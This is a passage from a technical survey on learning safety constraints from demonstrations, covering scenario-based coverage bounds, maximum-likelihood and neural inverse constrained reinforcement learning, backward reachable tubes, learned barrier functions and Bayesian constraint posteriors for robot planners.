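For an interval with two ends, discarding r decisions raises the chance of a bad estimate by an amount that depends on when the researcher chooses which ones to discard. If the split is fixed in advance, for example two from the top and one from the bottom, the binomial sum still applies with r extra terms. If the researcher looks at the data first and trims whichever ends shorten the interval most, any of r + 1 splits might be chosen, so the chance of a bad estimate is at most r + 1 times as large as with a fixed split. The table gives the chance that more than 10%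 of future decisions fall outside an interval based on 100 decisions.

| Decisions discarded | Split fixed in advance | Split chosen after seeing the data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 1 | 0.2% | at most 0.4% |
| 2 | 0.8% | at most 2.4% |
| 3 | 2.4% | at most 9.5% |

A researcher who wants 95% confidence can therefore discard three decisions with a fixed split, but only two with a free choice.

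The share of decisions left outside a region underestimates its violation probability. *A Theory of the Risk for Optimization with Relaxation* (2020) explains that optimisation pushes the boundary up against the decisions that remain, so new ones are more likely to cross it. The count should therefore include both the decisions left outside and those that determine the boundary. For the interval with 3 of 100 decisions outside, the count is 3 + 2 = 5, and the average violation probability with a fixed split is 5/101 rather than 3%. The 2023 theory counts in the same way, so if 8 decisions determine a region and another 3 lie outside it, k is 11.

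Discarding decisions reduces the estimate's coverage but doesn't make it less safe. The hull of the remaining decisions lies inside the hull of all of them, so if the feasible set is convex and the records are correct, every point in the smaller hull is still feasible. If a discarded record was false, removing it makes the estimate valid again.

### Coverage is not feasibility

These guarantees concern future decisions from the same source. They do not show that each point in the region is feasible.

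The smallest box around loads of (1, 1), (5, 1) and (1, 5) tonnes of sand and gravel contains (5, 5), a load of 10 tonnes, although no lorry carried more than 6. With a long enough record of similar loads, the researcher could be confident that 95% of future loads would fall in the box. That would still not be evidence that (5, 5) is allowed, because future lorries may never carry it either. Boxes need far fewer decisions than hulls to reach a given coverage because they include combinations that nobody has chosen.

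The guarantee also does not ensure feasibility when people break the rules. If one lorry in ten is overloaded, the interval will probably include some illegal loads, but the scenario bound on future loads remains just as valid.

A planner that searches the region for the best option chooses differently from the recorded people, because it moves to the edge of the region, often to a corner, where data are sparse. Maragno and colleagues' optimiser did this when it picked food baskets for which the predictions were unusually poor. Knowing that the violation probability is 5% for people's decisions therefore does not let us infer what share of the planner's choices are infeasible. Convexity can still guarantee that the planner's choices are feasible, as in CoCoRL, but that guarantee does not depend on the sample size.

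Bounding the infeasible part of a region requires drawing points from the region itself and testing them. Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026) do this in *From Global to Local* for a simulated racing drone, using simulated flights rather than observed decisions. They first find a conservative region of starting states from which the drone's learned controller should reach its target safely. To extend this region during flight, they draw random states from a ball around a point on its boundary and simulate a flight from each. If any flight fails, they shrink the ball to exclude its starting state and draw a new batch.

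When no flight in a batch fails, Smith and colleagues conclude with high confidence that only a small share of the states in the ball are unsafe. This share applies to states drawn in the same way as the tested ones, so a drone that spends its time in one dangerous part of the ball could fail much more often.

Only the last batch counts as evidence, because the earlier batches were used to set the ball's size. Smith and colleagues leave a guarantee for the whole procedure to future work, but a union bound gives a rough one. If a bad ball passes a single batch with probability β, then the probability that a bad ball passes in any of M rounds is at most Mβ.

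Fresh data can also measure the coverage of a region however the researcher found it, even by a complicated method such as fitting a polytope or training a neural network. If the researcher holds back 59 decisions while fitting and all of them fall inside the region, then with 95% confidence at most 5% of future decisions will fall outside it. However, those 59 decisions can't be used to improve the fit. *A Posteriori Probabilistic Bounds of Convex Scenario Programs with Validation Tests* (2019) uses held-back samples to tighten the bound that the support count gives.

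### Dependent records and changed populations

Every number above assumes independent decisions. If 100 recorded loads were independent, at most 3% of future loads would exceed the heaviest, with 95% confidence. But if they came from ten hauliers, each of whom always carries the same weight, there are only ten independent observations, and the bound for a randomly chosen haulier's load is 26%. Real hauliers vary their loads, so the correct bound lies between these figures, but a record of only a few hauliers may not be enough to locate it.

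The diet data have this problem in a milder form. If the 100 days include two from each of 50 people, it is safer to treat each person as one sample. In driving demonstrations, each state depends on the one before, so a thousand states from ten drives are not a thousand independent samples. The researcher can instead count each drive as one sample and require the region to contain all of its states. For a box in two dimensions, at most four drives are support points, and the guarantee then bounds the chance that a new drive ever leaves the box. Chatterjee and colleagues warn that their estimate, which uses the share of vertices, may also fail when observations depend on each other.

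Recording decisions until the bound looks good enough creates a less obvious form of dependence. The formulas above assume that N was fixed beforehand. *Complexity is an effective observable to tune early stopping in scenario optimization* (Garatti, Carè and Campi, 2020) develops a scheme that uses the observed support count to decide when to stop.

Even independent decisions give a weaker bound, or none, once the population changes. Suppose a new quarry will account for 20% of future loads, and the weights of its loads are unknown. If the old traffic stays the same, the bound for the bridge rises from 26% to 0.8 × 26% + 20%, or about 41%. This calculation requires knowing the new quarry's share. If the old hauliers all buy bigger lorries, the ten recorded loads give no bound.

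Sometimes we know how large the change could be. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) bounds the risk when an adversary can alter future cases within a given set of actions, even if the designers prepared for a different set. On the bridge, if every driver may add up to half a tonne after the weighing, raising the estimate from 7 to 7.5 tonnes preserves the 26% guarantee.

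Using the estimate can change the population it was inferred from. If the observer posts a 7-tonne limit, some hauliers will split their loads and others will start loading up to 7 tonnes. The old record then no longer describes the traffic, and the observer has to collect a new one.

At every step, Zieglmeier and colleagues' controller compares its prediction with the measured output, stores the error, and plans so that the limits hold under errors drawn at random from the store. In simulations of an aircraft and a two-tank system, it had far fewer violations than the same controller without the stored errors. The draws are independent, as the theory requires, but they come from the stored errors and not from the process that produces new ones. The guarantee therefore depends on how closely the stored errors resemble current ones, and a sudden disturbance will cause violations before its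 errors are stored.

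## The most likely forbidden states in a grid world

Sampling bounds show how much future traffic an estimated limit covers, but not which limit is most plausible. Finding the most plausible limit requires a model of how people choose among their options. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) applies such a model to agents moving through a grid to find the constraints that make the observed paths most probable.

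In their model, which Ziebart and colleagues proposed in 2008 for inferring rewards, people usually take good paths but sometimes take worse ones. If the constraints are C, a path ξ with total reward R(ξ) has probability

P(ξ) = e^(βR(ξ)) / Z(C) if ξ obeys C, and 0 otherwise

Z(C) is the sum of e^(βR) over all permitted paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number β measures how carefully people choose. At β = 0 they pick a permitted path at random, and when β is large they almost always take the best one.

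### Why unseen options look forbidden

Suppose three routes through a park are 2, 3 and 4 km long, the reward is minus the length, and β = 1. If all the routes are open, the model gives them probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. Of ten people who walk through the park, seven take the middle route, three take the long one, and nobody takes the short one. If the short route is open, the chance that all ten avoid it is about 1 in 57,000. If it is closed, Z falls to a third of its value, the probabilities of the other two routes triple, and the ten observed walks become 57,000 times more likely.

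In general, forbidding unused options with total probability p multiplies the likelihood of N observed paths by 1/(1 − p)ᴺ, which is greater than 1 whenever p is greater than 0. If the park also had a 10 km route, forbidding it would raise the likelihood by only 0.2%. Scobee and Sastry point out that if any combination of states and actions may be forbidden, the likelihood is highest when everything absent from the demonstrations is forbidden.

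The same thing happens on the bridge with the unposted limit. If loads are spread evenly between 0 and the limit u, the likelihood of the ten observed loads is proportional to 1/u¹⁰ for limits of 7 tonnes or more and zero for lower limits. It peaks at 7, the inner bound. The true limit is probably a little higher, since the heaviest of ten loads would rarely be exactly at the limit. A limit of 8 has 26% of the peak likelihood and a limit of 10 has 3%. A posterior combines the whole likelihood curve with a prior instead of keeping only the peak.

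If heavier loads earn the haulier more, the curve falls faster. With β = 1 and a reward of 1 per tonne, a limit of 8 is about 22,000 times less likely than a limit of 7. As β grows, the model approaches the earlier assumption that the haulier always carries as much as possible. But for any finite β, an unused option is never certain to be forbidden. Chou and colleagues' method would mark the park's short route as certainly closed, whereas under this model the walkers may have avoided it by chance.

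### Adding one constraint at a time

A useful estimate must forbid less than the unrestricted maximum does. Scobee and Sastry could have penalised large sets of constraints, but the number of possible sets grows exponentially with the size of the grid. Instead, they build their estimate from simple constraints, each of which forbids one state, one action or one feature of the environment. For example, a general model of cars might allow speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². For a particular car on a particular road, a speed limit might forbid states above 100 km/h, and a weak engine might rule out accelerations above 4 m/s².

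The algorithm is greedy, meaning that it takes the best single constraint at each step:

1. For each candidate constraint, calculate the share of paths that would break it at least once, given the constraints chosen so far.
2. Discard every candidate that a demonstration breaks.
3. Add the remaining candidate with the largest share.
4. Repeat until the next constraint would improve the fit by no more than a threshold d.

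The shares change after each step because forbidding one cell sends the expected paths through other cells. The algorithm also forbids any action that leads to a state with no permitted actions. It repeats this until no such action remains.

Scobee and Sastry measure the fit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model's distribution of paths matches the observed one. They don't use the likelihood because it depends on the number of demonstrations. Adding a constraint that blocks a share p of the expected paths makes every observed path 1/(1 − p) times as probable, which reduces the divergence by −ln(1 − p). With a threshold of d = 0.1, the algorithm adds a constraint only if it blocks more than 9.5% of the expected paths.

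This formula shows how the threshold controls the two kinds of error. The algorithm misses true constraints that block too few paths (false negatives), and it forbids some permitted cells because no demonstration happened to cross them (false positives). The table gives the chance that no demonstration crosses a single permitted cell that is exactly at the threshold.

| Threshold d | Share of paths a constraint must block | Chance that 10 demonstrations all miss the cell | Chance that 100 demonstrations all miss it |
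|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 0.7% | practically zero |

With a fixed threshold, more demonstrations reduce false positives but don't help find constraints that block few paths. A researcher with more data should therefore lower the threshold. Setting it to 3/N, where N is the number of demonstrations, keeps the chance of a false positive for a borderline cell at about 5%.

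The table assumes that the model correctly predicts how often people use the cell. Suppose a permitted cell leads only to an obstacle that the algorithm hasn't found yet. The model predicts that people will pass through the cell, but almost nobody does, so the algorithm may mark it as forbidden even after many demonstrations.

After i steps, the greedy algorithm's constraints are guaranteed to block at least a fraction 1 − ((i − 1)/i)ⁱ of the path probability that the best set of i constraints would block. This fraction is 75% for two constraints and 65% for ten, and it never falls below 63%. But a small loss in blocked paths can cause a large loss in likelihood. Suppose constraint A blocks 50% of paths, while B and C block 45% each and have no blocked paths in common. B blocks half of the paths that A blocks, and C blocks the other half. The algorithm picks A and then B or C, which blocks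 70% in total, although B and C together would block 90%. With ten demonstrations, B and C make the data 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, times more likely than the algorithm's choice. The guarantee also doesn't show that any of the chosen constraints is real.

### Tests on a grid and on a floor

Scobee and Sastry tested the algorithm on a 9 × 9 grid. Simulated agents travelled from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right, moving one cell at a time in any of eight directions and preferring short paths. Some states, some actions and one kind of terrain were forbidden. With 100 demonstrations and d = 0.1, every constraint the algorithm chose was a true one. It missed the ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because agents heading right would hardly ever make that move even if it were allowed.

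They then varied the threshold and the number of demonstrations, averaging over ten random sets of demonstrations for each combination. As the formula predicts, false positives became more common with lower thresholds and less common with more demonstrations. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the model matched the observed paths very closely, but many of its constraints were false. A close fit is therefore poor evidence that the constraints are right. Scobee and Sastry chose a threshold of 0.1 as a good balance. They don't give a rate for false negatives.

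In a test with people, 16 volunteers were recorded walking around an obstacle in the middle of a floor divided into cells one foot square. The reward was learned from walks across the same floor without the obstacle. The algorithm found some of the obstacle's cells but missed others, and it wrongly forbade three cells outside it. The missed cells mattered little for predicting these walkers, because the cells it found made all the obstacle's cells unlikely to be visited. A robot with a different destination might still plan a route through the missed cells.

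The probability formula is exact only if each action has a predictable result. The method also requires demonstrations that never break the rules, because a single violation removes the true constraint from the list of candidates.

### Neural networks in place of a list of cells

The greedy algorithm needs a finite list of states and actions and a known model of how the agent moves. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) drops both requirements. It trains a neural network to give each state and action a score between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed), and a path's score is the product of the scores of its steps.

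Training alternates between two tasks. One trains a policy to earn as much reward as possible under the current network. The other updates the network to raise the scores of steps in the expert's demonstrations and lower those of steps in the policy's own paths. The two changes cancel out where the policy and the expert go equally often. In Liu and colleagues' grid example, the first policy heads straight for the goal, so the region it crosses and the expert avoids becomes forbidden. The next policy tries another route, and the process continues until the policy behaves like the expert.

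A penalty on low scores discourages constraints that explain little, much as Scobee and Sastry's threshold does. The network never gives a score of exactly 1, so every path appears to break the rules slightly, and a strict ban would leave no permitted policy. Anwar and colleagues therefore allow a small expected amount of violation.

The change of method makes it uncertain both which states are allowed and which are forbidden. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm never forbids a cell that a demonstrator crossed, but a network can give a demonstrated state a low score, so the region it allows may exclude some observed decisions. It can also give an unvisited state a high score merely because the state resembles visited ones. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls such a network an "approximate feasibility indicator". The paper's method aims to recover part of the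 guarantee by seeking a constraint that is, with a chosen probability, at least as strict as the true one.

### States from which failure is unavoidable

*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* proves that, given an unlimited number of noisy but safe demonstrations, a learner that maximises the likelihood by forbidding everything unseen would forbid exactly the states from which the demonstrator could no longer avoid failure. Control engineers call this set the backward reachable tube.

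The proof has two steps. First, banning failures leads to the same best policies as banning the whole tube, because every path that enters the tube ends in failure, so safe demonstrations can't distinguish the two bans. Second, suppose an unconstrained learner and a safe expert both act with some randomness. The learner visits every state, while the expert visits every state except those in the tube. The best classifier for distinguishing them scores each state by the logarithm of the ratio of the learner's visit frequency to the expert's. A state that the learner visits twice as often as the expert scores ln 2, or about 0.69. In the tube the expert's frequency is zero, so the score is infinite.

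The result depends on a perfect classifier and on an expert who visits every state outside the tube. The expert is more likely to do so when the data cover many tasks. With limited data, the classifier can't distinguish safe states the expert never visited from states inside the tube.

The experiment used two simulated cars that had to avoid a circular obstacle while disturbances pushed them around. One could control its speed and steering strongly enough to back away from the obstacle against the worst disturbance. The other had less than half as much control and could barely reverse. The learner saw about 200 demonstrations from each car, with different starting points and goals. A numerical solver calculated the true tubes on a grid of 8 million cells, and the tube was larger for the sluggish car. The constraint learned from each car approximated that car's tube, with errors that the paper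 attributes to gaps in the demonstrations.

The learned constraint therefore depends on the demonstrator's vehicle. Suppose a car is driving at 20 m/s towards a wall. It needs 50 metres to stop with weak brakes that slow it by 4 m/s every second, and 25 metres with strong brakes that slow it by 8 m/s every second. A constraint learned from the car with weak brakes forbids being 40 metres from the wall at this speed. A car with strong brakes that started there would have no permitted plan, although it could easily stop.

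A constraint learned from the car with strong brakes allows that position, although the second car would be certain to crash from there. This is harmless if the second car's planner simulates the whole route with that car's brakes, because the simulation shows the route ending at the wall. It is dangerous if the controller checks only whether the next state is allowed.

The paper's own definitions imply that the transfer from a moderately agile vehicle to a less agile one doesn't cause excess caution, although the paper concludes that it does too. The less agile vehicle's tube contains the moderately agile one's, and from any state outside its own tube the less agile vehicle can stay outside forever. Avoiding the smaller tube therefore adds no restriction. In the braking example, the weaker car has to start braking 50 metres from the wall under either constraint.

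Anwar and colleagues report that their learned constraints transfer to agents with different bodies. This need not contradict the theorem, since an agent that can stop or turn almost instantly has a tube barely larger than the failure set. The tube paper notes that such agile agents are common in this literature. It suggests approximating the failure set by learning a constraint from each of several vehicles and keeping only the states that every constraint forbids, but it doesn't test this.

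### Safety filters built from demonstrations

A controller that checks only the present moment needs the tube of its own robot, and the theorem offers a way to learn it. Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, use a learned constraint to train a control barrier function. This is a function B that is positive at safe states, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. A filter watches the robot's ordinary controller and changes its commands as little as possible to ensure that

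(rate of change of B) + αB ≥ 0

If B is the distance to a wall and α is 0.5 per second, a robot 10 metres away may approach at no more than 5 m/s, and one 2 metres away at no more than 1 m/s. This filter suits a robot that can stop instantly. For a robot that can't, B must also account for speed, and a suitable B is hard to find by hand.

Yang and Sibai know how the robot moves and what its ordinary controller would do, and they learn the constraint by comparing the expert's paths with those of the filtered controller. They then simulate new paths, label each state as safe or unsafe according to the learned constraint, and train a network for B on those labels. The table compares the resulting filter with one trained on true labels and with ROCBF, an earlier method that treats the edge of the demonstrated region as unsafe. Each entry gives the percentage of runs that ended in a collision,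 then the percentage that reached the goal.

| Task | Labels from learned constraint | True labels | ROCBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that can stop instantly | 0.0, 80.6 | 0.0, 86.2 | 0.0, 9.8 |
| Balancing a pendulum | 0.2, 99.8 | 0.6, 99.4 | 5.0, 95.0 |
| Car at fixed speed | 1.8, 97.6 | 0.3, 99.6 | 69.3, 6.4 |
| Quadrotor | 17.1, 77.2 | 1.5, 98.0 | 75.0, 0.0 |

The learned labels worked about as well as the true ones for the pendulum and the car, but the quadrotor still hit the ground in about one run in six. Some of these crashes happened because Yang and Sibai had not retrained the barrier function in every round. When they did, which took about 25% longer, the collision rate fell to 9.3%.

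The method also forbade open ground far from the obstacle, because the expert paths were concentrated around it. This makes the filter more cautious than necessary but not less safe.

Results were highly sensitive to the cutoff score above which a state counts as unsafe. Yang and Sibai used cutoffs from 0.3 to 0.6 depending on the task, and recommend trying several on validation data. If the researcher chooses the cutoff by collision rate, somebody must be able to recognise a failure when it happens. That is easier than describing all failures in advance, but it means safe demonstrations are no longer the only source of information.

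### Trading caution against reward

*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* criticises the kind of path score that Anwar and colleagues use. A path's score is the product of its steps' scores, so one doubtful step can make the whole path look forbidden. Many slightly doubtful steps can do the same, since a path of 200 steps that each score 0.99 scores 0.13. A large reward can also cause the opposite error by drawing the agent through states that score around 0.5.

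The paper's own algorithm, SafeQIL, evaluates each step separately. A network estimates the probability that a state could have come from the demonstrations. Likely states receive mostly the task's normal reward, while unlikely ones receive mostly a penalty equal to the logarithm of that probability (−0.7 at 50%, −4.6 at 1%). A second term discourages value estimates for actions in unlikely states from exceeding a value taken from a matching demonstration.

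The tests used four simulated tasks. For each task, a person gave 40 demonstrations by keyboard without any violations. The table lists the average reward, then the average constraint cost, which measures violations. VICRL is an earlier method that learns a distribution over constraints, and the unconstrained learner ignores safety.

| Task | SafeQIL | VICRL | Unconstrained learner | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
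| Reaching goals among hazards | 5.3, 34.2 | 21.9, 63.0 | 27.5, 49.2 | 11.4, 0 |
| Circling within boundaries | 27.1, 29.3 | 26.3, 5.5 | 58.8, 392.2 | 24.3, 0 |
| Pressing buttons with a car | −3.8, 70.1 | −14.1, 34.7 | 19.5, 299.3 | 14.1, 0 |
| Pushing an object with a car | −0.6, 57.2 | −9.1, 55.8 | 1.5, 245.4 | 7.5, 0 |

SafeQIL reduced violations on every task, by between 30% and 93% compared with the unconstrained learner. The reward it lost varied widely across tasks. On the first task, it lost 81% of the reward and reduced violations by 30%, while VICRL had more violations than the unconstrained learner. On the last two tasks, SafeQIL's reward was negative. The human did better than SafeQIL on both measures in three of the four tasks, so much of the lost reward was not necessary for safety. Results also varied widely between the three training runs. On the button task, the standard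 deviation of SafeQIL's violations was 73, larger than their average.

Nearly all the methods gave a worse balance of reward and violations on the two tasks tested when they had two, four and eight times as many demonstrations. The paper suggests that the demonstrator's style changed between recording sessions, so that similar states were paired with conflicting actions. A convex hull can't have this problem, because new permitted decisions only enlarge it. The paper proposes giving the policy a memory of its recent steps, so that it can identify which style the demonstrator was using.

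## Probabilities over constraints for a cautious robot planner

Ten lorries have crossed the bridge with the unposted limit, and the heaviest weighed 7 tonnes. A dispatcher now wants to send a load of 8 tonnes. The inner and outer estimates leave that load undetermined, and the maximum likelihood estimate of the limit is 7 tonnes, which rules it out. A posterior gives the probability that the bridge allows the load. To calculate it, the dispatcher needs a prior, which is how likely each limit was before anyone watched the bridge, and a model of how hauliers choose their loads.

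Suppose every limit u from 0 to 10 tonnes was equally likely beforehand, and hauliers' loads are spread evenly between 0 and u. As before, the likelihood of the ten loads is then proportional to 1/u¹⁰ from 7 tonnes up and zero below. Because the prior is flat, the posterior has the same shape. Integrating it from 8 to 10, and dividing by the integral from 7 to 10, gives

P(u ≥ 8) = (8⁻⁹ − 10⁻⁹) / (7⁻⁹ − 10⁻⁹) ≈ 0.27

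The probability that the 8-tonne load is allowed is therefore about 27%, compared with 52% for 7.5 tonnes and 7% for 9 tonnes. A dispatcher who accepts at most a 5% chance of overloading the bridge can send up to 7.04 tonnes, only slightly more than the inner estimate.

Other assumptions give other answers for the same ten loads:

| Limits before the record | How hauliers choose loads | Chance that 8 tonnes is allowed |
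|---|---|---|
| All equally likely from 0 to 10 | Evenly up to the limit | 27% |
| Higher limits likelier, in proportion to their size | Evenly up to the limit | 30% |
| Half of all bridges rated at exactly 10, the rest spread evenly | Evenly up to the limit | 47% |
| All equally likely from 0 to 10 | Without regard to the limit, because their lorries hold only 7 tonnes | 67% |
| All equally likely from 0 to 10 | Preferring heavier loads, with β = 1 and a reward of 1 per tonne | 0.005% |

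A small change to the prior makes little difference, because ten loads outweigh it. The model of the hauliers matters much more, and more data may not show which model is right. If 100 lorries cross and none carries more than 7 tonnes, the first model reduces the chance that 8 tonnes is feasible to about two in a million, while the model with small lorries leaves it at 67%.

### Every obstacle that fits, with a weight on each

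In *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson put probabilities on obstacles in the same way. They start from the set of all obstacle parameters for which the demonstrations satisfy the KKT conditions. They prove that if the obstacle is a union of boxes, this set is also a union of boxes, in a space with one dimension for each unknown side. Their algorithm finds the largest box inside the set, removes it, and repeats until nothing is left.

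The two-step robot path from earlier shows what such a set looks like. The robot went from (0, 0) to (2, 0) by way of (1, 1), so if the obstacle is a single box, its top is at height 1. Suppose the room has walls at −1 and 3 and a floor at −2. There are two families of boxes that fit:

- Deep boxes have a bottom between −2 and 0. Their left side is between 0 and 1 and their right side between 1 and 2, because a wider box would cover the start or the goal.
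- Shallow boxes have a bottom between 0 and 1, above the start and the goal, so their sides can extend to the walls.

In the space of the three unknown sides, the deep family has a volume of 2 × 1 × 1 = 2 and the shallow family has a volume of 1 × 2 × 2 = 4.

To get probabilities, Chou and colleagues assume that a demonstration is equally likely under every obstacle for which it is locally optimal. The posterior is then the prior with the inconsistent obstacles removed and the rest scaled up to sum to 1. With a flat prior, the probability of any group of obstacles is its share of the remaining volume, so the deep boxes have a third of the probability. As with the loads in the fourth row of the bridge table, the demonstration rules out some obstacles without changing the relative probabilities of the rest.

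### Planning to a chosen probability of safety

The planner looks for the path with the best objective value among those that are safe with probability at least 1 − ε, where the user chooses ε. Suppose the robot now has to go from (0, −1) to (2, −1), stopping halfway across at (1, −d), and still minimises the sum of the squared step lengths. It hits the obstacle if the bottom of the box is below −d, which has probability (2 − d)/6 for any d up to 2.

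| Permitted chance of collision | Best stop | Sum of squared steps |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | (1, −1) | 2.00 |
| 10% | (1, −1.4) | 2.32 |
| 5% | (1, −1.7) | 2.98 |
| 0 | (1, −2) | 4.00 |

The last row shows what a planner confined to the inner approximation would do if it went under the box. Chou and colleagues also offer two versions that need no ε. One finds the safest path, and the other minimises the objective value divided by the probability of safety. In this example the second stops at about (1, −1.1), which is 85% safe.

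The numbers depend on the prior here too. The paper describes an alternative prior that weights boxes in proportion to their size, which produces more cautious paths. In the example, it raises the chance that (1, −1) is inside the obstacle from 17% to 31%, and a robot that accepts a 10% risk has to go down to −1.72 instead of −1.4.

With many unknown sides, the volumes are harder to add up, so the planner chooses the path together with a few boxes in parameter space. The path must be safe for every obstacle in the boxes, and the boxes must hold at least 1 − ε of the probability. The path's probability of safety under the belief is therefore at least 1 − ε, and it may be higher because the path may also be safe for some obstacles outside the boxes. When the dynamics or the obstacle's shape are too complicated for this method, the planner samples obstacles from the belief and plans against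 those, and the guarantee no longer holds.

The robot also learns while it moves. Suppose it tries the stop at (1, −1) and bumps into something. Only deep boxes with a bottom below −1 remain possible. The chance that (1, −1.4) is unsafe rises from 10% to 60%, so the robot has to replan. The point (−0.5, 0.5), which had an 8% chance of being inside a wide, shallow box, is now certainly safe. If the planner can list the possible observations before the robot sets off, it can compute a contingency plan for each in advance.

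### Tests on a quadrotor and an arm

In the first experiment in Chou and colleagues' paper, a simulated quadrotor carried a load of uncertain weight past an obstacle of uncertain size. After one demonstration, the obstacle's extent and the control limit were still partly undetermined. Controls were certainly safe up to a squared magnitude of 97.85 and possibly safe up to 100. The quadrotor had 30 time steps to reach a new goal, and no path could satisfy every possible constraint in that time, so a planner restricted to the inner approximation would have had no plan.

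The first plan took the robot over every possible obstacle and risked exceeding the control limit. The table gives the number of violations, averaged over constraints drawn at random from the consistent set.

| Planner | How it treats the undetermined region | Average violations |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-based | Satisfies as much of the probability as it can, then replans | 0.54 |
| Scenario approach | Draws constraints at random and satisfies them all, stopping before the problem becomes impossible | 1.30 |
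| Optimistic | Avoids only what is certainly forbidden, plus a margin | 9.10 |

The scenario planner uses the same sampling idea as the guarantees on future decisions, but it samples possible constraints instead of observed choices. It did worse than the belief-based planner because it had to satisfy every constraint it drew, while the belief-based planner could choose which possible constraints to ignore.

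The belief also predicted how often the quadrotor would fail. The first plan satisfied 69% of the possible constraints. The plans made after each successive violation satisfied 55%, 56%, 74% and 98% of the constraints that were still possible. These figures give an average of about 0.52 violations, close to the observed 0.54, and the full predicted distribution matched 500,000 simulated trials. But the simulation drew the true constraints from the same uniform distribution that the planner assumed, so the match confirms the calculation but doesn't show whether real obstacles are distributed that way.

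The second experiment used a seven-joint robot arm, which had to move from below a shelf to above it. Two demonstrations had revealed part of the shelf. The planner swung the arm around the uncertain region, and the arm hit an unmodelled box on the lower shelf. The contact sensor could detect only that some part of the hand was touching something, so the update required at least one of 300 points on the hand to be in collision. No single box could explain both the demonstrations and the contact, so the algorithm allowed two boxes and calculated a new belief, and the arm reached the goal.

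With demonstrations and the assumption that obstacles are box-shaped, the planner turned the arm's joints through a total of 8.19 radians. With imperfect demonstrations that a person gave in virtual reality, the total was 7.78 radians. The same type of planner with neither demonstrations nor the box assumption needed 18.24 radians, but this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from each. An optimistic planner needed 143.31 radians because it treated each blocked movement as a separate fact and kept trying nearby movements that were blocked by the same shelf. Updating is slow. Processing a contact with 300 candidate points took about half an hour.

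A third test compared the belief directly with the inner approximation. A quadrotor had to fly through a maze with five partly known obstacles, described by 30 parameters, and it could sense obstacles within two metres. All the planners minimised control effort. The planner that stayed inside the guaranteed safe set had a control effort of 6.29, while an optimistic planner averaged 5.51 and the belief-based planner averaged 1.28. The belief-based planner achieved this without more collisions, under an extra rule that it must always be able to see a possible obstacle in time to brake.

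### Sampling constraints instead of listing them

Chou and colleagues can describe the posterior exactly because they work with boxes and a flat prior. *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown, 2022) estimates a posterior over constraints from demonstrations that may be incomplete or suboptimal, in environments where actions have uncertain results.

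The usual tool for such problems is Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws samples from a distribution that is too complicated to write down. In the park with three routes, under the earlier model with β = 1, two walkers are about nine times more likely to both avoid the short route if it is closed than if it is open. Suppose that open and closed were equally likely beforehand. The sampler starts with one possibility, say "closed", and repeatedly proposes switching to the other. It always accepts a switch to the likelier possibility, and accepts a switch to the less likely one with a probability equal to the ratio of their likelihoods, here about 11%. In the long run it spends about 90% of its steps on "closed", which is its posterior probability.

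When many cells could each be forbidden, each proposal changes one of them, and the share of samples in which a cell is forbidden estimates its probability. Unlike maximum likelihood, this method leaves the probability for a rarely used option close to its prior value. Closing a 10 km route through the park makes ten walks only 0.2% more likely, so the posterior probability that the route is closed stays almost exactly at its prior value of 50%. Maximum likelihood would infer that the route is closed, and the threshold that Scobee and Sastry use would leave it open, but neither would indicate that the walks are almost no evidence either way. Papadimitriou and colleagues point out that a posterior can guide active learning, in which the learner requests the most informative demonstrations. In the park, it would ask about the 10 km route.

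Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, replace the model of how people choose paths with a model of how they rank them. A person sorts demonstrations into groups, such as good, bad and very bad. If demonstration i is in a better group than j, and their average rewards per step are rᵢ and rⱼ, the probability of that ranking is

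e^(βrᵢ − m) / (e^(βrᵢ − m) + e^(βrⱼ))

The margin m makes the model require a larger reward gap between some groups than others. Without it, the model would capture only that a good path is better than a bad one, not by how much. The learner takes the ordinary reward as given and samples which features carry a penalty and how large each penalty is. It evaluates each candidate without training a new policy, the step that makes most other methods slow.

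In tests on two simulated robots that had to stay below a certain position, the new method's average squared error in locating the limit was 0.073 and 0.20. An earlier method that learns from unranked demonstrations had errors of 69.7 and 103.4, because it placed the limit near the robots' starting point, and it took six to seven times as long. The comparison is uneven, since the new method received 100 demonstrations labelled bad and the earlier one received no labels. Papadimitriou and Brown also chose the margins using nearly perfect information, keeping the values that reproduced the true gaps between groups.

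Two features of this method reduce its value to a cautious planner. It returns only the most probable set of constraints, although, according to the paper, the full posterior could be used to design safer policies. It also represents each constraint as a penalty, and as in the two-street example, a penalty of the wrong size may not prevent a violation once the goal changes.

### Choosing the confidence level directly

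A method that infers a posterior over constraints must still give the planner a specific constraint to follow. According to *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, by Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, earlier Bayesian methods use the average constraint, with no assurance that it is at least as strict as the true one. The paper's method lets the user set the probability that the learned constraint is at least that strict.

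The method estimates the fraction of people who would judge each path safe. A neural network compares the path with every demonstration and produces two numbers, which act like counts of evidence for and against its safety. The counts define a beta distribution, the standard way to describe uncertainty about a fraction. At a confidence level of 90%, the path's score is the value that the fraction exceeds with 90% probability.

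Suppose the network finds the equivalent of nine demonstrations in favour of a path and none against. The score is then 0.89 at 70% confidence and 0.79 at 90%. At 90% confidence, the score rises to 0.98 with 99 demonstrations in favour, while a path unlike any demonstration scores 0.1. More data therefore loosen the constraint, and a higher confidence level tightens it. If the resulting policy earns too little reward, the user can collect more demonstrations or accept a lower confidence level.

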